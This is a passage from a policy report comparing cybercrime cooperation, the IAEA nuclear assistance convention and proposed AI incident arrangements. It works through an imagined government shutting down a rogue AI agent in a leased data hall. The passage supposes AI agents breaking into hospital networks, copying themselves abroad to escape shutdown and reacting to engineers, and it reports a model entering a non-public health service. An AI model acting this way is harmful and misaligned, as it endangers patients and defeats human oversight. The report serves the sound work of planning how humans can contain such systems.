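The 45,000 figure is harder to interpret. Computer Weekly's *Interpol obliterates cyber criminal infrastructure* reports that police in Macau alone targeted 33,000 fraudulent websites, but it is unclear whether the total includes them. Bangladesh made 40 arrests and Togo ten, so those two countries may account for more than half of the 94 arrests. Police in some of the 72 participating countries may be unable to shut down a server.

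INTERPOL has sometimes published the share of suspicious addresses taken down as well as the total, which is more informative than a total alone. INTERPOL (2024) reported that police in 95 countries took down 76 per cent of about 30,000 suspicious addresses in Synergia II, which implies that about 7,200 stayed up. It reported a share of 79 per cent for Operation Secure, which involved 26 countries in early 2025 (INTERPOL, 2025). The lists were different, so the higher figure does not show that police had improved. The percentages also don't show how many addresses were back online a month later, which is a serious omission because customers of bulletproof hosts find new servers quickly.

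### Hours from request to disconnection

Evaluators distinguish outputs, which a programme produces directly, from outcomes, which are the changes that follow. Training a police officer is an output, because she may never get a case, or her commander may not let her pursue it. Taking down an address is closer to an outcome, but it is still only an output if the criminals move to another. The Council of Europe's one-page summary of its Global Action on Cybercrime (GLACY) projects lists mostly outputs under "Project Impact", including the number of countries reached and the training of more than 235 professionals in international cooperation.

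The table pairs some common counts with outcomes that would matter more to a state asking for an AI system to be switched off.

| Usual count | Better measure |
|---|---|
| Officials trained | Share still in the job two years later who can disconnect a test server |
| Laws passed | Share of orders that operators obey and courts uphold |
| Contact point opened | Hours until somebody able to act replies |
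| Addresses taken down | Share still offline after 30 days |
| Requests received | Hours from request to confirmed disconnection |

The last measure is the most useful because a delay at any step lengthens it. A government could test it by renting a harmless server from a commercial data centre and asking a foreign partner to send an unannounced request to take it offline. Observers would record when the duty officer read the message, when someone identified the operator, when an official signed the order and when the server stopped responding. If the process took twelve hours and nine of them were spent finding someone with authority to sign, more technical training would be a poor use of money.

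To show that a programme had caused an improvement, evaluators would also need a comparison group. Help usually arrives in stages, so they could compare those who get it early with those still waiting, without asking donors to refuse help to half of the countries that want it. Ghana, for example, planned about a dozen response teams for different sectors and had set up three by 2023, for government systems, finance and telecommunications. Running the same test in sectors with and without a team would have given a rough comparison at little cost, though the sectors that got teams first were probably better prepared already.

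### What has gone wrong

American officials and experts from international bodies told GAO that countries had trouble keeping highly trained staff. A police investigator who learns digital forensics can usually earn more at a bank. The Council of Europe had a milder version of this problem at its Bucharest office, which manages the cybercrime projects. The Council had to raise salaries there by 40 per cent because they were so far below those at comparable organisations.

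Ghana trained trainers and added cybercrime to judges' regular curriculum so that knowledge would not be lost when one person left. This probably works better for judges, who tend to stay on the bench, than for engineers. A secure budget also helps, but even with these measures, a country with three specialists could lose all of them within a year.

Some governments have used cybercrime laws against their critics. The Philippines, which took part in GLACY from the beginning, had extended its libel law to the internet in 2012, and a court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa under it in 2020. In Nigeria, a GLACY+ country, the authorities used a "cyberstalking" clause against journalists, and the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS held in 2022 that the clause violated freedom of expression. The Budapest Convention requires neither offence, and the Philippine law is older than GLACY. But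 training police and judges strengthens their ability to apply the whole statute, including the parts that donors dislike. A power to disconnect servers within hours would carry the same risk, as Kenya's order against its broadcasters suggests.

Donors can also duplicate each other's work. Experts told GAO that American agencies did not collaborate enough and were hard to get information from. In Ghana, some donors avoided this by working together. The Council of Europe's *GLACY+: Ghana's Joint Regional Introductory Judicial Training on Cybercrime and Electronic Evidence* describes a course for 21 officials that GLACY+ organised with two other European-funded programmes and the Cyber Security Authority. If each of the four partners reports 21 people trained, their reports will add up to 84 people instead of 21.

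Financial controls do not detect any of these problems, because an office can spend its money correctly on a course that changes nothing. An audit in 2024 confirmed the Bucharest office's risk management and internal controls, according to the Council of Europe, and other reviews found that the office met its contracts with donors.

### Years of preparation for an emergency of days

The first GLACY project started in 2013. According to Cybil Portal's *Global Action on Cybercrime*, Tonga opened a national response team in July 2016 and Senegal joined the treaty that December, but the Philippines and Morocco joined only in 2018, two years after the project ended. Ghana moved fairly quickly, taking about two years from the start of its reforms to bring the treaty into force, three to pass its Cybersecurity Act and six to build an authority of 100 people. The enforcement results in the State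 Department's evaluation came from projects active over a five-year period.

A government that discovers a dangerous AI system this week can therefore use only what earlier programmes left in place, such as a power to seize equipment, a contact point that somebody answers, or an engineer who has practised isolating a tenant. By 2020, Ghana's reforms had given it the first two, at least on paper.

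The current cybercrime courses were not designed for AI systems. The Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime Enhanced (GLACY-e)* lists four objectives for the successor project, covering laws and policies, police, courts, and regional "hub" countries, and none of them mentions AI. According to a Council of Europe summary, Ghana is one of eight hubs that share their experience with neighbours, and INTERPOL runs the police part. If someone wrote an AI module, the network would be a cheap way to spread it to many countries.

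Separately, UNESCO and the Dutch digital infrastructure authority began a project in 2023 that includes training for European bodies that supervise AI. Checking that a company complies with AI rules takes different skills from entering a data hall and cutting off a tenant. To show that such training has improved emergency response, organisers should time a test disconnection before the first course, because they cannot reconstruct that baseline afterwards.

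Cybercrime courses teach investigators to keep a suspect's computer running until they have copied its memory, because that evidence disappears when the power goes off. A module for police would also have to teach them when not to wait, because people could die during the delay if an AI agent on the computer is attacking a hospital. Officers would need to know beforehand who may decide to give up the evidence, and technicians would need to know how to disconnect the network first, since that leaves the memory intact.

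## Nuclear emergencies: the Assistance Convention and the Georgian recovery of 2002

The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how governments can call in foreign nuclear experts. States adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. It settles in advance questions that governments would otherwise have to negotiate during an emergency, such as who directs the visiting experts and who pays if they damage something. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes on requests and coordinates the help. Georgia used the Convention in January 2002, after three men had found two powerful radioactive sources in a forest.

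### What the Convention requires

Article 2 of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) lets any state party that needs help ask for it, whether or not the emergency began on its own territory, so a country downwind of an accident can ask too. The request can go directly to another government or through the IAEA. Article 2 uses the word "may", and nothing in the Convention obliges a state to ask for help or lets other states send it uninvited.

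The requesting state should specify what kind of help it needs. If it can't, it works this out with the assisting state, which is useful because a government with few experts may not know what to ask for. A state that receives a request must "promptly decide and notify" the requesting state whether it can help and on what terms. The Convention sets no deadline in hours, and a state can decline without giving a reason. The IAEA, by contrast, must provide suitable resources it has set aside for such cases, forward the request to states that may have what is needed, and coordinate their help if the requesting state wants it to.

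Unless the two sides agree otherwise, Article 3 puts the requesting state in overall charge of the work on its territory. The assisting state, after consulting the requesting state, names someone to supervise its own people and equipment. The requesting state must protect those people and equipment and provide what local facilities it can.

The assisting state may offer help for free. In deciding whether to charge, it must consider, among other things, the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. If it does charge, it can waive the bill later.

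Articles 8 and 10 protect the visitors. Once the host has accepted them, it can't arrest or prosecute them for what they do on duty, or seize their equipment. They must respect its laws and stay out of its domestic affairs. If their work injures people or damages property in the host state, the host may not sue the assisting state, and it must deal with any claims others bring. It also has to compensate the assisting state for dead or injured staff and lost equipment. The only general exception is wilful misconduct.

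These terms strongly favour the assisting state, presumably because few governments would send engineers into a radiation accident if a local court could imprison or bankrupt them. A state can opt out of the main immunity and liability clauses when it joins, evidently because the drafters expected some governments to object, so a host state and an assisting state may have to check which clauses bind them both.

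Three shorter provisions would also matter in a computer emergency. Each state must keep a contact point available at all times. Both sides may use confidential information only for the agreed assistance. Either side may ask to end the assistance at any time, after consulting the other.

### How a request passes through the network

The Convention also requires states to notify the IAEA of experts and equipment they could lend. Since 2000 the IAEA has kept a register of these resources, now called the Response and Assistance Network (RANET). According to IAEA (2019), it covers 46 capabilities in eight areas, including finding lost radioactive sources, measuring radiation and treating patients. India was the 35th country to register, according to the IAEA. By March 2024 the number had reached 43, Gulf Today (2024) reported when the United Arab Emirates joined.

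The network's manual, IAEA (2018), describes what a country should prepare before a request for help. Its experts need valid passports, vaccinations and a signed statement that they are willing to go. It should have customs papers ready so that instruments do not get stuck at a border. Where local infrastructure has been destroyed, the team should bring food, water and protective equipment for 72 hours. The country must update its entry at least every two years, and the IAEA can remove a team judged unfit in a review.

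A request then goes through these steps:

1. The requesting state's designated authority or its mission in Vienna contacts the IAEA's emergency centre through a secure website, by fax or by telephone.
2. A manager at the centre checks that the request concerns a nuclear or radiological emergency and appoints an assistance officer.
3. The officer searches the register for the right capabilities. If it is unclear what the state needs, the IAEA can first send a team to assess the situation.
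4. The officer alerts the contact points of suitable countries, which decide whether to make an offer.
5. The requesting state accepts the offers it wants, and everyone signs an action plan that covers the tasks, dates, money, confidentiality, safety and immunities.
6. The teams travel to the site or help from their own laboratories and offices.

Registering does not oblige a country to help, so the fourth step can fail. The fifth could be slow because several governments have to sign the same action plan. However, information and advice do not require a plan, so an expert could start answering questions by telephone before the governments have signed.

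### Two hot objects near the Enguri dam

The sources in Georgia came from Soviet generators that turned the heat of radioactive strontium into electricity. Eight of them had powered a radio link between the Enguri hydropower plant, which Georgia now shares with Abkhazia, and another plant under construction. When construction stopped, nobody looked after the generators. By the end of the 1990s, somebody had taken them apart and removed the sources from their shielding. Georgia recovered two pairs of sources in 1998 and 1999.

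Three men from the village of Lia found another pair on 2 December 2001 while collecting firewood, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014). The metal cylinders weighed 8 to 10 kilograms each and had melted the snow around them. The men decided to spend the night in the forest and use the cylinders as heaters. Two of the men lay with their backs about 10 centimetres from the cylinders for an hour or more. The men began to feel ill within about three and a half hours of first touching the cylinders, and they vomited through the night.

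One man saw a local doctor two days later but did not mention the cylinders, and the doctor treated him for poisoning. The men went to hospital only on 22 December, after burns had appeared on two men's backs and the third's hand. Doctors there recognised radiation sickness.

| Date | Event | Days from Georgia's request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2001 | Three men find the sources | 33 before |
| 22 December | Doctors diagnose radiation sickness | 13 before |
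| 29 December | A Georgian team locates the sources | 6 before |
| 4 January 2002 | Georgia asks the IAEA for help | 0 |
| 5 January | The IAEA's first team leaves | 1 |
| 6–7 January | Bad weather defeats an attempt to recover the sources | 2–3 |
| 27 January | The second team's mission begins | 23 |
| 2–3 February | Georgian workers recover the sources | 29–30 |
| 21 February | Two of the men enter hospitals in Moscow and Paris | 48 |

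Georgia made a separate request for treatment abroad on 31 January 2002, and two of the three men reached hospitals in Paris and Moscow three weeks later. Blood tests put the three men's average whole-body doses at about 4.4, 3.1 and 1.3 gray. Without treatment, around 4 gray kills roughly half of the people who receive it. The man with the lowest dose left hospital in January 2002. The man with the highest dose needed repeated skin grafts in Paris and went home in March or April 2003 (the IAEA gives both dates). The third man was treated in Moscow and died of multiple organ damage on 13 May 2004.

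### Who supplied what

Georgians did most of the recovery work. Physicists and ministry staff wrote the plan. Georgia built a 5.5-tonne lead container, made special tongs, and adapted an old army truck to carry the load. It trained 41 people, assigned 24 of them to the operation, and funded the operation from the state budget.

The IAEA helped train the team, checked the plan against international safety standards and supplied badges that recorded each worker's dose. Its specialists also advised the Georgian doctors and briefed the 18 doctors who screened about 300 local people. The screening found no radiation injuries. A French institute analysed the patients' blood, and France and Russia each treated one man in a specialised hospital.

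This was close to the arrangement in Albania, where the American team looked for intruders and the Albanians removed them. It worked in Georgia because the core of the recovery team had handled abandoned sources before, although the country lacked specialised hospitals and some instruments. A country without physicists or a radiation service would have needed foreigners to handle the sources. The Convention allows this, but it was not tried at Lia.

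The IAEA concluded that the response had been adequate. Specialists from the Georgian, French and Russian bodies involved helped to write or review the IAEA's account, so they were partly judging their own work. They did report mistakes. A tarpaulin over the truck scattered radiation back towards the workers. The container's lid was hard to close on a slope, so someone had to adjust it by hand next to the open container.

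### Forty seconds at a time

Each source gave off about 600 millisieverts an hour at a distance of one metre. (A millisievert is a unit for the harm that a dose of radiation may do.) Georgian rules allowed an emergency worker to receive 20 millisieverts. Dividing the permitted dose by the dose rate gives the longest time that anyone could work a metre from one source:

20 millisieverts ÷ 600 millisieverts per hour = 1/30 of an hour, or 120 seconds.

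The planners halved the permitted dose to 10 millisieverts, which cut each worker's time to a minute. The leader signalled each worker to stop after 40 seconds, and the next person took over. Workers waiting their turn stood at least 20 metres away. The dose rate falls with the square of the distance, so at 20 metres it was about 1.5 millisieverts an hour from each source. The tongs were more than two metres long for the same reason.

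The team took three and a half hours to drive the last 18 kilometres through fresh snow behind a tractor, then loaded both sources in 20 minutes. The highest dose recorded on any badge was 1.16 millisieverts, about a seventeenth of the legal limit.

Georgia had no technical reason to hurry. Rocks and earth partly shielded the sources, their steel capsules were sealed, and the nearest village was several kilometres away. The IAEA thought Georgia could have marked the area, warned local people and waited until spring. The government went ahead in midwinter because residents were becoming frightened.

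Two of the eight sources were still missing when Georgia began a search in June 2002 with the IAEA's support. According to the IAEA, people had already recovered over 280 radioactive sources in the country since the mid-1990s. The two sources were still missing twelve years later.

### If the sources had been in Abkhazia

The village nearest to the sources lies just below the Enguri dam, in territory that the Georgian government controls. If the men had found the sources in Abkhazia, Georgia could still have asked for help, since its request would have been valid for any part of its recognised territory. But the Convention would have required Georgia to direct the work and protect the visiting team, and an action plan like those used today would also have committed it to "unfettered access" to the site. Georgia could have agreed to these terms but could not have met them. The Abkhaz authorities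 could have provided access, but they could not have made the request, because only states can use the Convention and no state recognised Abkhazia in 2002.

A physics institute in Sukhumi, Abkhazia, held highly enriched uranium when war broke out in 1992 and Georgian staff fled. Russian specialists who entered the building in 1997 reportedly found the uranium missing. Estimates of the amount range from about 650 grams to 2 kilograms, much less than a simple bomb needs. The IAEA has no police and could not have entered Abkhazia by force to look for the uranium, even if Georgia had asked it to.

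Since September 2022 the IAEA has kept experts at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupy. Ukraine agreed to their presence, but they also depend on Russia for safe passage and access inside the plant. They observe, report and advise, but cannot give orders. Inspectors at an AI data centre in occupied territory would probably have, at best, the same access and powers. They could help other states learn what was happening there, but could not switch off the machines.

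### How often states ask

The IAEA's *Experts Assess Implementation of International Conventions on Nuclear Emergency Response* reported that the network had been "mobilized several times in the past decade". That is few requests for a network of its size, and a country that has registered a team may wait many years before anyone needs it. The typical emergency involves a worker who has accidentally handled a radioactive source used in industry or medicine, rather than an accident at a power plant.

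Japan did not request assistance under the Convention after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the worst since Chernobyl, so the network played no part in the response. Japan has many nuclear engineers and accepted help directly from the United States and other governments. The Convention permits such arrangements, so the lack of a request does not prove that the Convention failed. But nobody has tested the network in the kind of disaster that led states to adopt the Convention.

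States can receive help without being members of the IAEA or signatories of the Convention. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident*, Georgia was neither when its government asked the agency to assess the site of an accident at Lilo, in which 11 people had suffered long exposure to high doses. The agency did so, and the World Health Organization helped with the patients.

Exercises make up for some of the missing experience. Smith (2019) describes one in which some countries sent requests and others replied with detailed plans for helicopters, instruments and medical support. Fifteen IAEA staff worked on it over three days and nights. An earlier exercise in 2013 and a survey of members in 2016 led the IAEA to add capabilities to the register, including one for mapping radiation measurements.

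In June 2025 Romania hosted an exercise that simulated an accident at its Cernavodă power plant, and more than 75 countries took part. Large exercises like this can reveal a dead telephone line or an unclear form. They reveal much less about whether a government would ask for help in a real emergency, because officials know that admitting weakness in an exercise will not harm them.

### What an AI treaty could copy

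The rules on direction, costs and immunity would need few changes for an AI treaty, since visiting engineers raise much the same legal questions in a data centre as at a nuclear emergency. The treaty could also copy the advance registration of teams and the rule that advice needs no signed plan. If a local technician has access to the racks, a specialist abroad could talk him through isolating one tenant within minutes. By comparison, the first team at Lia left a day after the request, which was quick for people who had to travel.

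The liability clause is harder to copy. In the forest there was almost nothing for the recovery team to damage. A foreign engineer who disconnected the wrong customer in a data centre could cause losses of many millions of dollars, and under a clause like Article 10 the host would have to deal with every claim. A poor country might decide it could not afford to ask for help. The treaty could limit claims or create a fund that richer states or AI companies pay into.

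The confidentiality rule would forbid visitors to use a company's model weights for anything except the emergency. The host's own officers would still have to keep the disks and be skilled enough to recognise copying.

### Why an AI system is a harder case

Georgia took a month to recover the two strontium sources at Lia, but the delay did no harm once people knew to keep away, because the sources could not move on their own. An AI agent could copy itself to another country while governments were still signing the action plan, and the assisting team would then need that country's consent too.

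Radiation is also easy to measure. A simple instrument shows where the source is, how long a person can stay near it, and whether the area is clean afterward. Officials have no comparable instrument to confirm that the last copy of a model is gone. They also could not calculate a safe working time, as the Georgians did, because an AI agent may react to what the engineers do. Even with good instruments, searchers failed to find two of Georgia's eight sources, and a search for AI copies would probably miss more.

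Independent experts would also be harder to find. Most of those who worked on the Lia accident came from public institutes and hospitals, and none had a product to protect. The people who understand a particular AI system best may work for the company that built it. They might play down the danger or try to keep the system running, while a rival's engineers would have a reason to exaggerate the danger and to study the model. RANET accepts resources from private firms if their government certifies them as suitable. An AI register would also have to record who employs each expert. Its rules could require company engineers to work alongside evaluators from a government institute, but few countries have such an institute.

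States would also need an organisation to run the system. The IAEA had existed for almost thirty years when states adopted the Convention, and its emergency centre has 29 permanent experts and over 200 staff on standby, according to Energy Jobline's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. Without an office to respond to requests for help, an AI treaty would provide little more than a list of contacts, which the UN already has for cyber incidents.

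The most serious objection is that the Convention depends on a state asking for help, and a government that protects an AI company would not ask. Making requests compulsory would be difficult, because somebody would have to decide when a state's own efforts had failed, and governments have disagreed about that since the "unwilling or unable" doctrine appeared.

Even a voluntary treaty would make it harder for a government to pretend that it is unable to act. At present a government can say that it had nobody to call, or that no foreign team would come on acceptable terms. If it had joined a treaty that supplied the contact point, the teams and the terms, and still did not ask for help, other states would have good reason to treat it as unwilling rather than unable.

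## Arrangements proposed for AI emergencies, tested on an imagined request for help

No treaty sets out how states request and provide help in an AI emergency, as the Assistance Convention does for nuclear emergencies. By late 2026 governments had a few published plans and an alert channel between the United States and China, which neither country had described in detail. Most of these arrangements depend on a government being able to reach the machines, so they offer little to one that can't.

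### Plans that take access for granted

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and share more information, including by tracking computing resources, and that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Some of this would help a weak host state, since a government that tracked computing resources would know about a server hall before anything went wrong there. But none of the recommendations in the study's summary deals with a country whose authorities cannot carry out a shutdown. The closest is a general call for more international coordination.

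Gruetzemacher sorts emergencies into three classes by how much infrastructure the authorities have to restrict. The lowest, Class 0, covers measures that affect at most one data centre, such as those for an incident that the developer can easily stop without outside help. This ranking by size does not work well for a weak host state. An agent running in a single hall would belong in Class 0, yet a government with no specialists and an uncooperative tenant might need foreign help immediately. In Class 1, the authorities shut down whole computing clusters or parts of the network. He points out that this assumes the system depends on infrastructure they can access and control. He worries that the system may have spread, but the assumption also fails if a militia holds the road to the building.

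For accidental incidents he proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic measures set up beforehand and easy to reset. At the global level they would include protocols, negotiated in advance, for cutting links between countries. He leaves geopolitics aside, so he does not discuss whose consent such a protocol would need.

A third proposal, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), mentions help directly. It uses eight criteria to sort incidents into three classes. "Escalate" means that states have to coordinate, "alert" that support for a country's capacity or an exchange of information is warranted, and "discard" that no international response is needed. The definition of an alert does not specify who would give the support.

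The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". A developer's loss of control over its system is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, even if no one has been harmed. Yet the one test case from the loss-of-control category, an autonomous agent pursuing its own aims, was classified only as an alert. None of the eight criteria directly addresses whether the state where the machines are located can act. One criterion is whether containment requires international coordination. An official could read that as covering a host state without engineers, but the researchers use it to measure how far an incident has spread across borders.

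They also found that any request for help would be delayed, because the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced models mostly require companies to report an incident only after it has caused harm. In California, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A host state that relied on a foreign developer's legal duty to report might therefore not learn of an incident in time to prevent the harm.

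A draft treaty from November 2025 would work much earlier. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote it to stop companies and governments from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train models and track AI chips to check compliance. The tracking would make it much easier for a host state to find the machines. But the treaty is mainly meant to prevent dangerous training, and the researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

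### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text describes a channel for "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". The difference could matter if an official had to decide whether the channel covered an ordinary agent on rented servers, though it may be only a matter of taste.

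Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel in November as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not explain who would staff it, which incidents count or what either side should do after an alert. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country.

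The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China said in its account of the meeting that there would be more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

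The channel connects only the US and Chinese governments, so a third country cannot use it directly. OpenAI has said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the incident involved an American model and an Australian victim, an alert to Beijing would not have helped. A small host state could at best ask Washington or Beijing to pass a message to the other.

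The government might also hesitate to ask for help. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. A government that reported an incident involving such a customer would give the United States evidence for a dispute that has little to do with the emergency.

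The United Nations has moved more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI and a yearly dialogue for governments to discuss it. Neither can order a shutdown or send engineers. The UN's directory of cyber contacts remains the closest thing to an emergency service.

### What a state would sign in advance

A government could shorten the negotiations in an emergency by giving advance consent, that is, by agreeing beforehand to defined acts under defined conditions. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, took up the idea of agreements drafted before a crisis in March 2026. The law permits advance consent. The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the articles on state responsibility, explained in its commentary that a state may consent to a foreign act beforehand or while it is happening. (If the state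 agrees only afterwards, it merely gives up its right to complain.)

The American ship-boarding agreements, which Deeks suggested as a model, show how short the wait for an answer can be. Under the 2004 agreement with Liberia, the United States may ask to board a Liberian-flagged ship in international waters if it suspects that the ship is carrying material for weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia acknowledges the request but does not answer within two hours, the United States may treat the silence as consent. A government will be more reluctant to accept this rule for a building in its own capital than for a ship far from its coast.

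An agreement for AI emergencies could therefore set different rules for different acts. The table gives a hypothetical example, and no state is publicly known to have signed anything like it.

| Act | Who approves it for the host state | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign specialists advise local staff by telephone | Duty officer | No help |
| A foreign agency blocks one tenant's network connection from abroad | Head of the regulator | Agreement after two hours |
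| A foreign team works in the hall beside local officers | Minister | Refusal |
| A foreign agency disables servers from abroad | Minister and a judge | Refusal |
| Foreigners copy model weights or use force against people | Nobody | Never allowed |

Silence counts as consent only in the second row, because the host can undo a mistaken network block within minutes. The agreement would also have to name the states that may help, set an end date and require a report on each operation. The clauses on costs, immunity and command could come from the nuclear convention and the American mission to Albania.

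The host's parliament would still have to pass a law allowing an official to disconnect a tenant and foreign specialists to assist, because an agreement between states does not bind the company that rents the machines.

The most important choice is who can activate the agreement. If only the host can, nothing happens when its ministers are asleep, in hiding or unable to agree. If the assisting state can do so whenever it judges the host unable to act, the agreement amounts to the "unwilling or unable" doctrine with the host's advance consent. States could instead give the decision to a panel of engineers from several countries, which would be fairer but slower. The judges who examined Libya needed thirteen months.

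A host also has to be able to withdraw its consent. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo's consent to the presence of Ugandan troops had not been open-ended, and that Congo needed no particular formalities to withdraw it. An agreement on AI emergencies could likewise let the host withdraw consent to an operation under way without formalities, giving the visitors a few hours to hand over and leave. It could require longer notice, perhaps six months, to end the agreement as a whole, so that a minister under pressure from a data-centre company could not cancel it on the day of the emergency.

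### Cuba, Cyprus and the case against signing

States have good historical reasons to distrust such agreements. In a 1903 treaty, Cuba consented to American intervention to preserve Cuban independence and maintain a government able to protect life, property and liberty. The United States occupied the country on that basis from 1906 to 1909, and the clause lasted until 1934. In 1960, Cyprus accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there.

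Both treaties let the stronger state decide when the condition had been met, and both stated a purpose without specifying what that state could do to achieve it. A permission to block one tenant's connection for 48 hours is much harder to stretch into an occupation. It could still be abused on a smaller scale, such as to take a rival's AI company offline or to search a data center that holds other people's data.

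Another objection is that a host country could be pressured into signing. A country that wants advanced chips needs American export licences, and Washington could make a licence conditional on advance consent. The host would then have agreed only formally. Consent obtained by threats of force is legally invalid, but the law is much less clear about economic pressure. A later government might also resent being bound by its predecessor's consent.

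Giving the decision to a group of states reduces the danger of abuse, but the group may not act. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity if the heads of state decide to, but the Union has never done so.

The case for advance consent to telephone advice and short network blocks seems stronger than these objections, because the acts are small, the host can reverse them, and a few hours could matter a great deal. A state would be wise, though, to insist on approving each operation that disables servers from abroad.

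### An imagined request from a willing government

The following case is imagined, and every delay in it is an assumption. The government controls its capital, wants to act, and has an AI regulator with six employees. Near the capital, an operator leases a 10-megawatt hall to a foreign company that rents out servers by the hour. If each AI server draws 10 kilowatts and cooling adds another 30 per cent, the hall holds about 770 of them:

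10,000 kilowatts ÷ (10 × 1.3) kilowatts per server ≈ 770 servers.

At ten o'clock on a Friday evening, another country's incident-response team warns that an AI agent running in the hall is breaking into a hospital network. The agent is using a customer's account without the customer's authorisation, and nobody has prepared for such an emergency.

The government is unaware of the problem for the first ten hours, because the warning arrives in a general mailbox and no employee reads it until eight on Saturday morning. The government could have avoided this delay on its own with a duty telephone.

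In hours 10 to 16, the employee tries to find the machines. The employee first checks that the warning is genuine by calling the sender's government at a number from the UN directory. A public registry shows that the foreign company holds the internet address. The operator confirms that the company rents the hall, but only the company knows which server is using the address, and its staff abroad take most of the day to answer. The government needs help from the company or the company's home state to identify the server.

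Getting a court order takes from hour 16 to hour 36. The regulator has no power to disconnect anyone, so a prosecutor applies under the law on hacking. The judge wants evidence she can put in the file, and the foreign team has to ask its superiors whether it may share some. The judge signs the order at ten on Sunday morning. Foreign help can get evidence to the court sooner, but only the host's own officials can issue the order.

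The operator could have cut the hall's connection on Saturday without any order, but it feared a lawsuit from its tenant.

Between hours 36 and 38, two police officers and an official drive to the hall and wait for a technician with keys. The government needs no help with this.

*Hours 38 to 44: cutting the connection and the power.* The official could have the whole hall taken offline within minutes, but that would disconnect every other customer too. She decides to isolate only the 40 servers the company has named, and waits for a foreign specialist who can guide the technician by telephone. By six on Sunday evening the servers are offline and switched off.

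*Keeping the system off after hour 44.* The police seal the racks and the company suspends the account. Somebody has to inspect the racks, because the electricity meter is of little use for detecting a restart. The 40 servers and their cooling use about 520 kilowatts, or 5 per cent of the hall's load, and ordinary changes in demand could hide that. A foreign team could do the inspection well, and could also examine the disks under the host's control.

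The next table compares this weekend with one in which the government had already appointed a duty officer, required each tenant to name a technical contact, passed a law on emergency disconnection and put a judge on call.

| Step | Assumed hours, unprepared | Assumed hours, prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the problem | 10 | ¼ |
| Find the machines | 6 | 1 |
| Issue the order | 20 | 1 |
| Reach the site | 2 | ¾ |
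| Cut connection and power | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 4 |

Reading the message and getting the order take 30 of the 44 hours, and neither delay is a technical problem that visiting engineers could solve. Different assumptions would change the total, but these two steps would probably remain the largest delays for a government of this kind.

Even with advance consent, a foreign team would arrive too late to help in the first four hours. Consent would matter most for the inspection afterwards, or if nobody on site could follow instructions by telephone. Without anyone to follow instructions, the hall might have to stay completely offline until the team arrived, and a signed agreement could save another day or more of negotiation.

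### The same hall in a breakaway region

Suppose the prepared government faces the same emergency in a region it has not controlled for years. The duty officer again reads the warning after 15 minutes. An hour later she knows which local provider uses the address, but the operator hangs up on her, and the foreign company behind the lease says it deals only with the regional authorities. An hour after that, the judge signs an order that nobody can deliver.

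The government still has several things to try and should start them all at about the same time, a little over two hours after the warning.

The state can send the evidence to the regional authorities and to any foreign state that protects them, as Georgia might for a server in Sukhumi. The reply time is the least certain assumption in the example. If the regional authorities agree after 12 hours, their own electricians could shut off the servers within about 16 hours of the warning.

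The government can ask transit providers to discard traffic to and from the hall. If the region's cable runs through government-held land, this could work by the fourth hour, as quickly as in the capital. If the traffic leaves through another country's carriers, as it did in occupied Kherson, the government needs that country's help.

It can also cut the power line, if it controls one. Nearby homes would lose power at once, but the hall could switch to diesel generators. At the generator efficiency assumed for the scam compounds, a 10-megawatt hall burns 60,000 litres of diesel a day, so a full tank of 120,000 litres would last two days. After that the hall would need two road tankers a day, and the regional authorities control the road.

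Advance consent has a different value here than in the capital. A visiting team could not get past the checkpoints, but a foreign agency might disable the servers from abroad, and the recognised government's consent would make this lawful towards the host state. Disabling them would probably be slow, since an agency that had never studied the hall's network might need days or weeks. A mistake could also damage equipment that the region's hospitals use.

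The assisting state would also have to scrutinise the request. A government in conflict with a breakaway region benefits from harm to the region's economy, so it could describe an ordinary data centre there as an emergency. The assisting state should therefore insist on evidence from the victim as well as the host.

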